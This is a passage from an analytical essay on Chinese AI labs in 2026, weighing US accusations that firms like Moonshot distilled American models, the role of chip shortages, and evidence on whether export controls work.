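American officials emphasize a different explanation, distillation. To distill a stronger model, a lab sends it many questions, saves the answers and any visible reasoning, and trains its own model to produce similar output. The lab can also have the stronger model grade its own model's attempts. This saves compute because the lab's model would otherwise have to find good answers by trial and error. Many companies distill their own large models into smaller ones, but the dispute is about distilling a rival's model in violation of its terms of use.

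In July Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5 on a large scale to build K3 (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). On 8 September three US security agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness" (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*). The companies allegedly hid behind a gray market of intermediaries called transfer stations and shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers. The agencies called distillation the core of the companies' AI development.

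The agencies' figure makes that last claim doubtful. Meituan trained LongCat 2.0 on 35 trillion tokens, and even 100 billion distilled tokens would be 0.3% of that. Distillation on this scale can't replace pretraining, but it could matter a lot in the later stages, when a lab uses far less data to teach a model to reason, write code and act as an agent. Mowshowitz thought K3 was "somewhat distilled" and closer to American models in these later stages than in pretraining, as one would expect from a lab with good examples to copy but too little compute.

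Some of the details are also wrong. The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The list includes GPT-5, which came out in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in September. Every Claude model on the list is newer than the original R1, which came out in January 2025. DeepSeek may have used these models for later versions, or the agencies may have combined several episodes. These mistakes are a reason not to rely on the details, though they don't refute the general charge.

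Beijing rejected the accusation the next day. ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) quotes a foreign ministry spokesperson, Mao Ning, who attributed Chinese progress to technological self-reliance. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that the commerce ministry called distillation a neutral technique that American companies also used, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies. These replies defend the technique in general but don't address whether the six companies got around American restrictions to use it.

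Moonshot's denials in July were more specific. On 21 July, before reports of Kratsios's accusation, an executive, Huang Zhenxin, rejected rumors that K3 was a copy of an existing model and credited K3's design. After the accusation, another employee, Randy Xia, joked that training a new frontier model in the 15 days between Fable's release on 1 July and K3's would be a world record, according to 华尔街见闻's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*. Axios dates Fable 5 to June, so Moonshot may have had longer. Xia's argument rules out Fable as the source of most of K3's abilities, because Moonshot must have begun pretraining such a large model before Fable's release. But a few weeks is probably enough to add some of Fable's answers to the last stage of training.

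Dean Ball of OpenAI attacked K3 for undermining the business of frontier labs but conceded that distillation couldn't account for its performance. His concession carries some weight because he works for a competitor. Shen (2026) reports in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that other researchers pointed to a lack of evidence for the accusation. The Decoder suggested that distillation might explain why K3 was so weak at hacking. That could be right, since American labs try to stop their models from helping with hacking, which leaves less to copy. But Moonshot might also have put little effort into this skill.

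The best evidence that distillation is widespread comes from Chinese documents. In *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026), Reuters reviewed more than 300 papers, patents, job advertisements and other records, and found Chinese organizations using increasingly sophisticated ways to train on American outputs. How much distillation contributes is much less clear. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that neither the agencies nor Anthropic, which made its own accusations, measured this. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that distillation might cut the compute a lab needs severalfold but probably not tenfold, which would make it a large part of the explanation but not all of it.

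Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent concluded that Chinese companies "can never get ahead of us" because they distill American models. That is true of a lab that only copies, but a lab can also train a distilled model further on problems whose answers a computer can check, and the result may be better than the American model in those areas.

### Good models, few users

A lag in months measures a model's quality, which evaluators can test with only a few copies of the model. Serving millions of people takes far more chips. At one byte per parameter, K3's 2.8 trillion parameters alone fill the memory of 20 H200s.

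Within 48 hours of K3's release, Moonshot said that demand was close to the limit of its computing clusters and stopped accepting new consumer subscriptions. Zhipu had rationed its coding service earlier in the year. AISI estimated that a long hacking test would cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 at the developers' advertised prices, but a low price doesn't mean that a lab has the capacity to take new customers.

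Publishing the parameters gets around part of the problem, because companies outside China can then run the model on their own chips. The model reaches more users, but much of the money may go to whoever runs it. Lambert argues in Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) that the long-term race between open and closed models depends more on economics than on ability. Zhipu, at least, can raise money for chips more easily than it could when Tang spoke. CAISI notes that the company's market value rose from $7 billion at its January listing to $65 billion in July, on 2025 revenue of $105 million. The supply of chips therefore probably limits Zhipu more than before.

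Chips therefore explain the shortage of capacity much better than they explain the difference in quality.

### Do the controls work?

Many supporters of export controls think they work with a delay. AI chips last for years, so a lab can keep using those it bought before a ban or through gaps in the rules for some time, while its rivals move to better ones. If this is right, Chinese companies should first run short of capacity for users and experiments, and their models should fall further behind later. Chinese companies did run short in 2026, but the published measurements don't show their models falling further behind. Supporters can reasonably reply that renting kept the shortage from getting worse, but unless they say how long the delay should last, their explanation fits any result.

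Opponents say the controls speed up Chinese self-sufficiency by giving Huawei and the toolmakers customers who would otherwise buy foreign products. They would expect Chinese chips to improve quickly and labs to start training on them. Some of this happened too. Meituan trained a large model on Chinese chips, Huawei's chairman said the company had overtaken Nvidia in China, and a Chinese company reportedly began producing immersion lithography machines. But Huawei was still making less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia, and a memory shortage could lower that figure. The controls also weren't the only cause of these changes. Beijing wanted self-sufficiency before 2022, and in 2026 it kept out hundreds of thousands of H200s that Washington was willing to let Nvidia sell.

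Both effects can be real on different timescales. Chinese labs would then be short of compute for the rest of the decade, and American controls would become much less effective in the 2030s as Chinese factories caught up. This combined view fits 2026 better than either view alone, though partly because it predicts little about any single year.

The year was a poor test of how much chip access matters. Washington loosened one control in January and left chip rentals open until November, while Beijing blocked most of the chips that Washington had approved. A better test starts on 17 February 2027, when foreign data centers will need licenses for large leases to Chinese customers. If access to Blackwell chips kept the lag short, the lag should grow in models that labs train after that date, and evaluators might see this by late 2027. If American companies also stop distillation in the same months,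 it will be hard to tell which change made the lag grow.
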